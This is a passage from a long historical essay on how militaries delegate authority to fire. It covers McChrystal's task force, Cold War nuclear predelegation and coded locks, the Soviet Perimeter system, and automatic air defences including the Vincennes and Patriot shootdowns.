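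Other controls replaced McChrystal's approval. Six days a week, the task force held a video conference that lasted nearly two hours and eventually drew thousands of people. Units and intelligence agencies reported what they had found, and McChrystal discussed it with them in front of everyone, so officers far away learned how he thought. In the illustration's terms, this reduced b, the gap between his aims and theirs. He also sent liaison officers to partner agencies, choosing people his own units hated to lose because weaker ones would not have won the partners' trust.

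Shared equipment stayed under central planning. The firm's presentation includes a timetable for one night that allots surveillance, aircraft and medical evacuation to the teams, followed by revisions. A team leader had wide latitude in carrying out a raid, but he could not simply take a helicopter that another team needed.

McChrystal's account is persuasive about the speed of decisions. Delegation's share of the increase in raids is harder to judge, because the task force also gained analysts and intelligence from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies. Its members had also passed some of the most demanding selection in the US forces, so b was probably small before the conferences began. An infantry division could adopt similar conferences more easily than it could find people who meet that standard.

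The effect on the war is even less clear. Violent incidents across Iraq rose from about 1,400 a week in September 2006 to nearly 1,800 in the summer of 2007, when the task force had been raiding at the higher rate for a year. They fell below 200 a week by the end of 2009. Shultz thinks the raids badly damaged al-Qaeda in Iraq, but he also credits 30,000 extra US troops, a new counterinsurgency strategy and the Awakening, in which Sunni tribes turned against the insurgents. In Anbar province, where US Marines had allied with the tribes, weekly attacks fell from 450 to about 150 in the first months of 2007. Most of Shultz's evidence about the raids comes from interviews with the task force's own commanders. McChrystal told him there was no "finite target set" against which to count the losses.

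Dana Priest and William Arkin wrote in the Washington Post in 2011 that, according to two senior commanders, the wider command to which the task force belonged found the right building or person on its raids only about half the time. If that rate held in Iraq, the teams went after the wrong building or person about nine times in August 2004 and 150 times in August 2006. Human Rights Watch (2006) published soldiers' accounts of prisoner abuse at Camp Nama, the task force's detention site at Baghdad airport. Interrogations there supplied leads for further raids, so weak supervision of interrogators could send teams to the wrong target as well as harm prisoners.

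### How far to decentralise

The US Army issued its main publications on mission command in 2012 and replaced them with *Mission Command* (2019). The 2012 versions had used "mission command" for a philosophy, a set of staff tasks and a technical system. Stenson and Crisco (2019) explain in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* that the revision reflected lessons the Army had learned since 2012. It brought back the older term "command and control" for the tasks and kept "mission command" for the Army's approach to them. It also added competence to the list of principles, which already included mutual trust and disciplined initiative.

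More recent revisions have mainly concerned drones. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Army updates doctrine across force to integrate drone lessons* describes the March 2025 version of the Army's operations manual, which tells commanders to protect their forces against constant observation. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, an Army War College article, still takes its definition of mission command from the Army's core publication on the subject. It argues that AI could condense the large amount of battlefield information without reducing front-line commanders' autonomy.

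Lythgoe argued that the value of decentralisation depends on the mission, the enemy and the terrain. He thought officers who want to push every decision to the lowest possible level treat it as good in itself. His examples include the Israeli brigades of 1956 and the battle of Kursk in 1943, where German initiative mattered little against a Soviet defence that had had time to prepare.

He expects a shared understanding of the commander's intent to fade quickly in combat, so he proposes a repeating cycle. The commander explains his intent and coordinates his units with as few controls as the task allows. His subordinates act on what they find and report back, and the commander uses their reports to coordinate the next step. An air assault needs strict control at first because helicopters, artillery and infantry must arrive in the right order, but the commander should loosen control as soon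 as the troops are on the ground. Junior officers would have to stop seeing every request for a report as micromanagement.

Lythgoe agrees with his opponents that American commanders usually control too much. He cites research in which officers selected for the Army War College scored lower than the general population on openness to experience, a trait that goes with taking risks, and future brigade commanders scored lower still. A personality test is indirect evidence of how someone will command in battle. Lythgoe also thinks commanders confuse uncertainty with risk. If an officer knows that the enemy is likely to cut off any unit that crosses a certain river, he should forbid the crossing. If he does not know what is beyond the river, tighter control will make it harder for his troops to respond to what they find.

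Vandergriff, one of the writers Lythgoe was answering, holds a less extreme view than the one Lythgoe attacks. He says that mission command is not a "free for all", but complains that the US Army copied the German vocabulary without the demanding selection and education that made German officers trustworthy, and then tried to turn the idea into a process it could measure. He overstates how tolerant the Germans were when he writes that commanders rarely, if ever, reproached a subordinate for showing initiative, which does not describe the army under Ludendorff. But his point about preparation answers part of Lythgoe's case, since better-trained officers need fewer controls for the same task.

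Peacetime routine makes such preparation harder. War Room, the Army War College's online journal, reports that students there named garrison bureaucracy as one obstacle to mission command, and that General Stephen Townsend and two fellow officers made the same complaint in 2019. Townsend and his colleagues wanted officers to practise mission command every day, in barracks as well as on operations. An officer who has spent ten years asking permission for routine matters will probably still wait for permission when the radio fails.

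## Authority to use nuclear weapons in the Cold War

An officer who waits for permission after the radio fails may lose a battle, and one who commands nuclear weapons may lose them to the enemy's first strike. But if he fires them without permission, he may start a nuclear war by mistake. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma. War on the Rocks explains that the weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, and never without such an order. These aims conflict because giving more officers the power to fire makes it more likely that one will survive to retaliate, but also that one will fire without an order.

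President Truman dealt with the problem by keeping the bombs away from the armed forces. In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of West Berlin, his defence secretary asked for custody of them, and Truman refused. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) quotes his answer, "this isn't a military weapon", from the diary of the official whose civilian agency held the bombs. Truman later relaxed the rule. Civilian custody could work only if there was time to hand the bombs over, and by the mid-1950s Soviet bombers could have attacked with a few hours' warning or less.

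### Eisenhower's advance instructions

President Eisenhower began with air defence, where there was the least time to act. *Memorandum From Lay to Gray* dates the first authorisation to 18 April 1956. It let commanders use nuclear weapons against attacking aircraft over the United States and its coastal approaches. On 22 May 1957 Eisenhower approved a broader authorisation that also covered retaliation. The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (1957) describes an earlier draft that limited commanders to the number and size of weapons they needed and required them to report any use to the president at once.

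Officials then spent more than two years turning the authorisation into instructions for particular commanders. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) shows that Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording so that nobody could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". The recipients included the heads of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic and of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers. Their authority lasted only until they could reach the president or his successor.

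The White House's *Summary of the existing plans for emergency use of nuclear weapons* (1964) gives the clearest account of the terms. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote it for President Johnson. It describes instructions that Johnson had approved that March, which were essentially the same as those Eisenhower approved in late 1959.

| Emergency | What a commander could attack | When he could act without the president |
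|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the United States from air or space | The attacking forces | If the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack |
| Imminent missile attack from the sea | Military targets at sea or in the air | If the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack |
| Nuclear attack on the United States that has already happened | The Soviet Union | After every effort to reach him |
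| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | The hostile forces, but not the Soviet Union itself | After every effort to reach him that was "consistent with the preservation of his command" |

Commanders had the most latitude where a mistake would do the least damage. Bundy attributed this to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons was a much less serious decision when they would hit only military forces. A nuclear rocket fired at the wrong aircraft high over the ocean would be a disaster for its crew, but it would not destroy a city. Bombers also flew so fast that delay was very dangerous. Both considerations favoured delegation for air defence. A mistaken attack on the Soviet Union would do so much harm that Eisenhower wanted the president to make that decision if he could be reached.

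The fourth case carried the greatest risk of starting a nuclear war. The instructions did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on US forces overseas. If Soviet tanks had overrun those forces in West Germany while the telephone lines to Washington were down, the American commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. The rule against striking Soviet territory was meant to keep such a battle from becoming a general war, but the National Security Archive points out that nobody knew whether the Soviet Union would have kept to similar limits.

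Eisenhower relied mainly on choosing and briefing a few people. He expected only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions, and each had to certify that he had shown them to nobody else. Eisenhower did not want them to pass the authority down without his specific approval, even to the general commanding the US Seventh Army in Germany. In June 1958 he said giving it to a local commander "would be getting pretty far out". In November 1959 he told Thomas Gates, the deputy defence secretary, to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about the letter and spirit of the text. Moltke had tried to achieve the same thing with thousands of officers through war games and staff colleges.

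The Joint Chiefs of Staff also imposed procedural controls. Their *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, required the commander to authenticate reports of a nuclear attack on the United States before retaliating, and to warn bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets. This warning could not apply to missile crews, because a ballistic missile cannot be recalled after launch.

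The public could not judge these arrangements because they were secret. During the 1964 election campaign, the Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, spoke about predelegation, and Johnson denied that commanders had such authority. Bundy suggested a statement in case Eisenhower accused Johnson of deception, but Johnson never corrected his denial. The first published references to the instructions appeared in the early 1980s.

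### Coded locks in Europe

John F. Kennedy saw the book containing the advance authorisations on 19 January 1961, the day before he took office. Eleven days later Bundy warned him that a subordinate commander who faced a large Russian attack and could not reach the White House could start a nuclear war on his own initiative. But Kennedy left the instructions in force. His administration acted first on the weapons in Europe, where the danger came from allied soldiers and intruders as well as American generals.

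By then the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces whose aircraft and missiles would deliver them. American law required the United States to keep custody of the warheads, but members of Congress who inspected the bases in late 1960 doubted that it was doing so. At a closed hearing of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962), its chairman, Chet Holifield, recalled finding "just a token custody". One base depended on commercial and local telephone lines to reach the supreme commander in Paris. Holifield worried about sabotage, and about a "Colonel's Revolt" in a country with an unstable government. Harold Agnew, a physicist advising the committee, suggested an electronic lock whose key Americans would hold.

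Kennedy and Bundy stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for such locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive. US units already had orders not to fire, or even make final preparations to fire, without specific authority from the American commander in Europe, according to a task-force report excerpted by OpEdNews, but these orders depended on the units' willingness to obey them.

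On 6 June 1962 Kennedy decided to fit locks to all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those of US forces. The order, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came with a technical memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that kept the weapon from working until someone entered a preset number. Bombs that could not easily take this lock would, for the time being, have a combination lock over the socket for the arming plug, which the bomb needed to detonate. For short-range missiles and artillery shells, troops would keep the plugs in safes designed to destroy their contents if someone broke in.

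The bomb could therefore stay beside the aircraft, with the crew trained and ready, while a distant headquarters held the number that unlocked it. Wiesner stressed that any level of command could hold the number. How much authority a lock withheld depended on who had it. In a crisis, headquarters could even give the number to the American custodian at the base, which would restore both the readiness and the risk that existed before the locks.

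Military leaders worried that the locks might keep troops from using their weapons when ordered to. General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Holifield's committee that communications would be "tenuous" in a nuclear war, and that American troops might be left with useless weapons if an explosion destroyed a headquarters. He and Holifield thought the locks made sense for weapons near allied troops but much less sense for those wholly in American hands.

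This objection was hard to meet. Suppose one headquarters holds the code that unlocks 100 warheads, and a surprise attack has a 20 per cent chance of destroying it before it can send the code out, leaving all 100 unusable. If three headquarters hold the code, and the attack has the same independent chance of destroying each, the risk falls to 0.8 per cent. The real improvement would be smaller, because an enemy would try to hit all three at once. But people in three places instead of one could now release the weapons without permission.

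Wiesner thought the first locks would give "probably decisive" protection against a deranged individual and would deter troops from unauthorised use in a crisis. He acknowledged that they could not guarantee to stop an organised group or a foreign power from using a weapon it had seized, because that required a mechanism that destroyed the weapon if someone tried to bypass the lock. The programme also had no device for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for infantry to fire from the front line.

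Locks also depend on the people who manage them. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman intercontinental missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that Strategic Air Command had defeated a similar control on those missiles by keeping the code set to eight zeros until 1977. The US Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code. American ballistic missile submarines had no locks that needed a code from outside throughout the Cold War, because the Navy feared losing contact with them. The Navy relied instead on requiring several crew members to act together.

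### Soviet weapons in Cuba

Four months after Kennedy's order, the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons in Cuba under two kinds of control. Its medium-range missiles, which could reach American cities, needed codes from Moscow, as far as the National Security Archive (2013) could establish. No codes were needed for the shorter-range weapons, which comprised 80 warheads for cruise missiles, 12 for Luna battlefield rockets and six bombs for aircraft. General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander on the island, and his subordinates were physically able to use these weapons and were restrained only by orders.

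On 8 September 1962 the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, and the chief of the General Staff, Zakharov, signed instructions telling Pliyev to prepare missile strikes on the United States "upon signal from Moscow", and a cruise missile strike on the US naval base at Guantanamo on a signal from the General Staff (Malinovsky and Zakharov, 1962, *Memorandum, Malinovsky and Zakharov to Commander of Group of Soviet Forces*). Pliyev could activate the air defences himself. The ministry drafted a separate order that would have let him use the short-range nuclear weapons against an American attack if he could not reach Moscow. This order closely resembled Eisenhower's fourth case, but Malinovsky never signed it.

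Historians still dispute whether Pliyev had the authority anyway. General Anatoly Gribkov, who helped plan the deployment, said in 1992 that Malinovsky had given it to commanders orally before they left. Other participants supported his account, also thirty years after the event. According to the Wilson Center's *Central Committee of the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Presidium Protocol* (1962), Nikita Khrushchev and some of his colleagues in the Soviet leadership briefly discussed using the weapons against an American airborne landing when they met on the night of 22 October, but put the idea aside.

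Any local discretion ended on 27 October. Malinovsky (1962), in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, told Pliyev: "We categorically confirm that you are prohibited from using nuclear weapons" without orders from Moscow. The telegram named the missiles, cruise missiles, Lunas and aircraft. The National Security Archive reads it as indirect support for Gribkov, since Moscow would have had little reason to forbid something its officers did not expect to do. But the word "confirm" suggests that the ban was already in force and that the leadership was nervous enough to repeat it.

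Moscow had good reason to be cautious. That day, two of Pliyev's deputies, unable to find him, ordered an air defence battery to shoot down an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft without Moscow's approval, and the pilot was killed. If American marines had landed and cut Pliyev's communications, a telegram would have done little to stop his troops from using nuclear weapons. The National Security Archive thinks they would very probably have used them at once. Washington did not know that the short-range warheads were in Cuba.

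After the crisis, Moscow first planned to leave these weapons on the island and train Cubans to operate them. Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's envoy, changed his mind after Fidel Castro ordered his gunners to fire on American aircraft. On 22 November Castro pleaded to keep the warheads and suggested hiding them in caves. Mikoyan refused, citing a Soviet law that did not exist, and on 1 December a cargo ship took all 98 warheads back to the Soviet Union. The United States had its own doubts about allies, but it fitted locks to its weapons and left them in place. Locks would have helped Mikoyan less, because he could not be sure that Castro would never seize a warhead and try to bypass the lock.

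Four Soviet submarines near Cuba each carried one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American destroyers found one of them, B-59, and dropped small practice charges to signal that it should surface. Its batteries were low, the heat aboard was stifling, and it had no contact with Moscow. It surfaced that evening among the ships hunting it. These events are well attested, but the claim that B-59 came close to using its nuclear torpedo rests mainly on the memory of one man, the signals intelligence officer Vadim Orlov. He said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered his crew to ready the torpedo and that Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer aboard, talked him out of it. Other Soviet submariners doubted this, and accounts of the captains' orders about the torpedo conflict. The episode does show that a crew with a nuclear weapon could be cut off and under what looked like attack, while the American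 sailors above did not know the submarine carried one.

### Perimeter

By the 1980s Soviet leaders feared that an American strike could kill them before they gave any order. In response they built Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985 and used rockets carrying radio transmitters in place of warheads. Once launched, the rockets would fly over the country and broadcast the firing order to the surviving nuclear missiles, so the system did not need intact cables or command posts.

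The journalist David Hoffman described the Soviet Perimeter system in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had worked on it. In a crisis the leadership would switch the system on, which amounted to predelegation. The system would then use sensors to look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and check whether it still had contact with the General Staff. If it detected explosions and had lost contact, authority would pass to a few duty officers in a deep bunker, who could launch the command rockets. Eisenhower's generals had to decide for themselves whether his conditions had been met, while Perimeter gave part of that judgement to sensors and software.

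Accounts differ on how much the officers had left to decide. According to Hoffman, designers considered a version with no humans, but the leadership rejected it. Former Soviet officials whom American researchers interviewed after the Cold War disagreed about whether anyone had built a fully automatic system. It is also uncertain whether the officers could have refused to launch, or would have seen refusing as part of their job. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service, but Russia has published little about its present form.

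Yarynich defended the system as a way to avoid a hasty war. A leader with an uncertain warning of incoming missiles could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the warning was true. Similarly, the National Security Archive says presidents approved the American instructions partly to reduce the danger of a catastrophic exchange. Giles David Arceneaux argues instead that delegating nuclear authority early in a crisis makes the crisis less stable. Advance authority can take pressure off the leader, but it can also allow a commander's mistake or a sensor error to lead to a launch while the leader is out of reach.

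### Promises of human control

Several nuclear powers have since promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. Britain said in June 2022 that it would maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times, whatever use it made of AI. In July 2022 Britain, France and the United States jointly committed to human control and involvement in all actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The United States repeated the commitment in its Nuclear Posture Review that October. On 16 November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia joined neither the three-power commitment nor the Lima statement.

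These are political statements, and none of them provides for inspection. The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, so software could still produce the warning on which a president acts. The three-power wording also covers the information behind the decision and its execution, but leaves each government to judge which actions are critical. Perimeter, as Hoffman describes it, might well satisfy the Lima statement, since a human would launch the rockets, even though the officers in the bunker would know little about the war beyond the sensor readings.

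## Air defences that can fire without a human decision

Soviet leaders reportedly refused to let Perimeter launch missiles without a human. Armed forces have been more willing to accept automatic fire for the smaller job of shooting down whatever is about to hit them. The Center for a New American Security (2021) traces American automation of air defence to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the threat of atomic bombers. In the late 1950s, the SAGE network turned radar reports into tracks and showed operators which defences were in range, but the operators still ordered each engagement. Anti-ship missiles left less time for people to make those decisions. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan explains in CSIS's *Maritime Security Dialogue* that the US Navy built its Aegis system to protect aircraft carriers from Soviet raids in which many missiles would arrive almost at once.

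### Sixty-seven seconds

A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second and appears on radar at 20 kilometres hits the ship about 67 seconds later. The crew has less time than that to decide, because the ship's own missiles need time to reach the attacker. If they average 600 metres a second and must meet the attacker at least 4 kilometres away, the crew must fire before it comes within 6 kilometres, 47 seconds after detection. To leave time for a second shot, including five seconds to see that the first has missed, the crew must fire at about 11 kilometres, 29 seconds after detection. An officer who takes ten seconds to judge each target can judge two in that time. If four missiles arrive together, he will be too late to allow a second shot at the other two. A gun that opens fire at 1.5 kilometres has five seconds to stop a missile before it hits.

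### Manual and automatic modes

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends a ship against missiles that have got past its other defences. According to the U.S. Navy, it can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets by itself, then check whether it has destroyed them. In automatic mode, its computer decides whether a tracked object is a threat and fires if it is, while in manual mode an operator fires the gun. The crew can also leave the gun in automatic mode but set it to hold fire.

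Aegis covers the whole ship, and its radar can follow more than 100 targets, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*. Software merges reports from different sensors into one track for each target. In the sequence set out by NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-systems command, operators then select a weapon, and the software calculates when to fire and where the missile should meet its target. Crews can also enter rules in advance, which the Navy calls doctrine. One rule might label any very high, very fast track as an assumed enemy. In its most automatic setting, Aegis can fire at tracks that match the crew's rules unless someone stops it. The crew then makes its main decision when it writes the rules, perhaps hours before Aegis fires.

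Patriot defends places on land against aircraft and missiles. According to MIT Technology Review, its computers classify each track and show it as an icon, and the system sends friendly aircraft a coded radio query. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

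John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a short-lived system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few friendly aircraft fly that high, but Patriot covers lower and much busier skies, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use that mode.

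### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and Iranian fighters. The airliner flew towards the ship and did not answer its radio warnings. About seven minutes after take-off, Vincennes shot it down with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

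Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, could compare the crew's testimony with data the ship had recorded. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the two differed on almost every important point.

| | What Aegis recorded | What crew members reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Identification signal | Only a code of a type that civil and military aircraft both use | Also a military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
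| Altitude | Climbing throughout, and above 12,000 feet when the captain decided to fire | Descending, to about 7,800 feet in several accounts |
| Speed | About 380 knots | About 450 knots in some accounts |
| Course | Inside a 20-mile-wide air corridor | Leaving its route for an attack position |

The investigators concluded that the false military code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. An operator had left his equipment listening to the area around the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away from it. A colleague then typed the label "F-14" onto the track. After that, the large screens that the captain used showed the mistaken label alongside accurate radar data.

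The altitude error is harder to explain. Small readouts at the consoles showed the correct figure, but the large screens could not show altitude. Navy medical experts thought that stress had led the man who kept reporting a descent to fit the evidence to the attack he expected. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the Navy's history office, instead attributes the error to a mix-up over track numbers. The airliner's original number, 4474, had passed to a US Navy jet that was descending far away. When the captain asked about 4474, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. The recordings give this some support, since one operator called up 4474 for five seconds and would have seen a speed of 448 knots. But the repeated reports of a descent came from a man at another console, and a single mix-up does not easily explain them.

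Humans controlled the decision to fire throughout, and Captain William Rogers turned the firing key himself. Before and after that, the officer at the air-defence console had to press several buttons in the right order, and he repeatedly pressed the wrong ones. Requiring several people to act was a safeguard, but it did not help because they all believed the same false report. Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on his senior air-defence officer, who did not check the readout in front of him. Elazar was in a similar position in 1973, when he kept the decision to cross the canal but depended on Gonen for the facts.

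Several people doubted that the aircraft was a fighter. An officer on Vincennes called out that it might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand in acknowledgement. Some crew members on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, thought it was a commercial flight. One told the inquiry that they had passed this on to a senior officer, who did not remember hearing it. Cox reports that the frigate's captain also judged it to be an airliner, but did not tell Vincennes because he assumed that the more advanced ship had better information.

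The Department of Defense investigation concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone. However, Aegis measured the aircraft's movements correctly but could not tell what type it was, and standing orders labelled every track from Iran "unknown assumed enemy". An automatic system that fired on that label might also have destroyed the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that knowing the correct altitude would have changed the outcome, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack.

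Crowe had reason to be lenient about the error. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* points out that his own first public account had wrongly described a fast, diving aircraft outside its corridor. He found no culpable conduct aboard the ship, but asked for displays that separated vital information from the rest and showed whether an aircraft was climbing. Displays are still a weak point, though for other reasons. In fiscal 2025 the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, still had concerns about the reliability of Aegis's display hardware and the stability of its software.

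### The Patriot losses of 2003

The US Army changed its mind about Patriot's automatic mode in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which came too fast for an operator to manage each step. Hawley recalls that the apparent success made the Army complacent. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning about reliance on the automatic mode, but it had no effect. The Army then cut training and put less experienced soldiers in Patriot crews.

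During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and shot it down. Commanders then wanted a second look before each shot, so they put the launchers on standby, which prevented them from firing, but left the system in automatic mode. Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile found no ballistic missile, locked onto a nearby US Navy F/A-18, and destroyed it. Three airmen died in the two shootdowns.

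The second loss shows how an improvised control can fail. The standby setting stopped the system from firing, but it also gave an order to get ready the effect of an order to shoot, and the officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended reprimanding him for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

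The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, identified three shortfalls. The coded query meant to identify friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft did not share a reliable picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone". Finally, the Army had set up Patriot to operate largely automatically against heavy missile attacks, and had trained operators to trust the software. But in 30 days Patriot engaged nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

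Those numbers make even rare errors serious. Two losses in 41,000 sorties is one in 20,500, but US Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements, so 18 per cent of them hit friendly aircraft. If the error rate per sortie had been ten times lower, about one engagement in 46 would still have been against a friendly aircraft.

Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) blames the Army's preparation more than the crews. It reports that tests had already shown the software misclassifying aircraft, but that this knowledge never reached operator training. Crews practised fixed drills, and their organisation encouraged "trusting the system without question". According to an Army briefing reported in *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), 12 years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had also weakened officers' ability to keep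 track of all the aircraft around them. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces both the Patriot losses and the Vincennes shootdown partly to the way the military buys and develops software.

### Which controls lasted

After the F/A-18 loss, the Air Force, which already had operational control of Patriot units, took away their authority to fire even in self-defence and required them to get its specific approval for each shot. This recentralisation made sense when the sky was full of friendly aircraft. But a ballistic missile often arrives too quickly for anyone to ask permission, so the rule left Patriot largely unable to fight. No more missiles came, so the Army never found out what harm the rule would have done. Hawley says that similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

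Other reforms were more limited. The Army added checks before firing, revised the software, and used cases like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the system's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and soldiers still moved on before they became experts. When operational tests departed from scripted scenarios, crews made similar mistakes.

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley supported this in 2007, but ten years later he doubted that people could supervise such systems reliably. Operators have little to do for long periods, so they lose concentration and get out of practice. The general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that if a crew is badly trained, an automated weapon is in effect fully automatic, even if the rules require human control.

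### Why armed forces accepted automatic fire

Hawley still thinks automatic fire is right when many missiles attack at once. He also warns that crews who trust the system too little hold it back when they need it. The case for automatic fire is strongest for a ship's gun on the open sea, which defends people who will probably die if it fires too late. Few friendly objects fly straight at a warship at 300 metres a second, so the class of targets is narrow. The gun's short range limits where it can do harm, and a crew is present to switch it off.

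In the terms of the earlier illustration, V grows within seconds, so even a fresh report to a superior is too old. The quantity b, the difference between what the weapon attacks and what its commander wants it to attack, is small as long as almost everything that fits the weapon's rules is a missile. Patriot had the same shortage of time in 2003, but b was much larger because thousands of friendly aircraft were flying nearby. Using Safeguard's logic there meant using it without a small b, one of the conditions that had made it acceptable.

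US policy allows this kind of defence. Scharre (2023) notes that the Pentagon's revised directive on autonomous weapons kept its requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. It also does not require its additional senior review for some supervised systems that protect crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks.

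### Attacks by many drones

Drones put pressure on defenders mainly through numbers. An operator has ample time to judge a single drone, which takes 400 seconds to cover 20 kilometres at 50 metres a second. But if each one takes 15 seconds to judge, 30 drones approaching together take 450 seconds, and the last few arrive before the operator has judged them. Drones are also harder to identify than anti-ship missiles, because a slow, low-flying object may be a light aircraft, a bird or a friendly drone.

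The public evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows more pressure to use automatic fire than growth in its use. The Navy's current Phalanx has an automatic mode and can engage drones as well as missiles, but the Navy does not publish how often crews use that mode. In the United States, the best-documented changes concern how quickly units can obtain defences. In a memo of 28 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered faster approval of radio frequencies, safety reviews and software for counter-drone systems (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A later version told officials to record delays and refusals as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Like William II's threat in 1888 to retire interfering officers, this puts pressure on the people who withhold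 permission, but in Vincent's accounts neither memo gives software the decision to fire.

Ammunition shortages also give commanders a reason to keep the decision to fire. The Washington Times (2026) reported in September that Western forces were firing advanced interceptors far faster than industry could replace them, after heavy use in Ukraine, in the Red Sea and against Iranian missiles. If an automatic battery fires its last interceptors at cheap decoys, it has none left for a ballistic missile that follows. Guns and interceptor drones cost less per shot, so wasting a shot on a decoy matters less, but mistakenly firing at a friendly aircraft is just as serious.

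## Approval of air strikes in Iraq, Syria, Gaza and Iran, 2014–2026

The United States and Israel both sped up approval of air strikes between 2014 and 2026, partly by letting lower-ranking officers decide and partly by using software to propose targets. They did so even though an officer approving a strike can choose when to attack more often than an air-defence crew facing an incoming missile can, and so ought to have time to check the target.

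### Iraq: from generals to advisers at the front

When the US-led coalition began bombing Islamic State in August 2014, generals kept most of the decisions. Brigadier generals, or officers of similar rank, ran the strike cells in Iraq, the control rooms that checked targets and assigned aircraft to them. The military calls the officer who can approve a strike the target engagement authority. Strikes that risked killing civilians needed approval from US Central Command, a four-star headquarters in Florida. USA Today reported in April 2016 that the Pentagon had passed this decision to the coalition's three-star commander in autumn 2015, and that in some areas he could accept a risk of ten civilian deaths.

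The battle for Mosul, which began in October 2016, led the coalition to delegate more authority over air strikes. Iraqi troops were fighting from house to house, and Islamic State sent car bombs at them, sometimes several in a day. If an adviser saw a car bomb coming, permission to strike it was of little use ten minutes later. In December General Stephen Townsend, the coalition's commander, let more officers near the front call in strikes without going through the cell in Baghdad. Townsend said that he had moved decisions closer to the fighting but had not relaxed the protection of civilians.

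In the earlier illustration's terms, V was growing by the minute, so the case for delegating was good. But an adviser who lives alongside Iraqi soldiers may worry more about their deaths than about the deaths of civilians he cannot see. His aims could then differ from his general's, which would make b larger.

### The strike of 17 March 2017

The coalition strike with the highest reported civilian toll went through the full approval procedure. At about 0700 on 17 March 2017, soldiers of Iraq's Counter Terrorism Service attacked a new part of Mosul's al-Jadida district, and two snipers fired on them from the second floor of a house. According to the *Executive Summary of the Investigation of the Alleged Civilian Casualty Incident* (Isler, 2017), Iraqi observers asked for a strike, and their battalion and brigade commanders agreed. An Iraqi air controller prepared the request with coalition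 advisers, and the strike cell in Erbil checked the request against its intelligence on the area. The target engagement authority chose a 500-pound bomb with a delayed fuse, expecting it to damage only the second floor.

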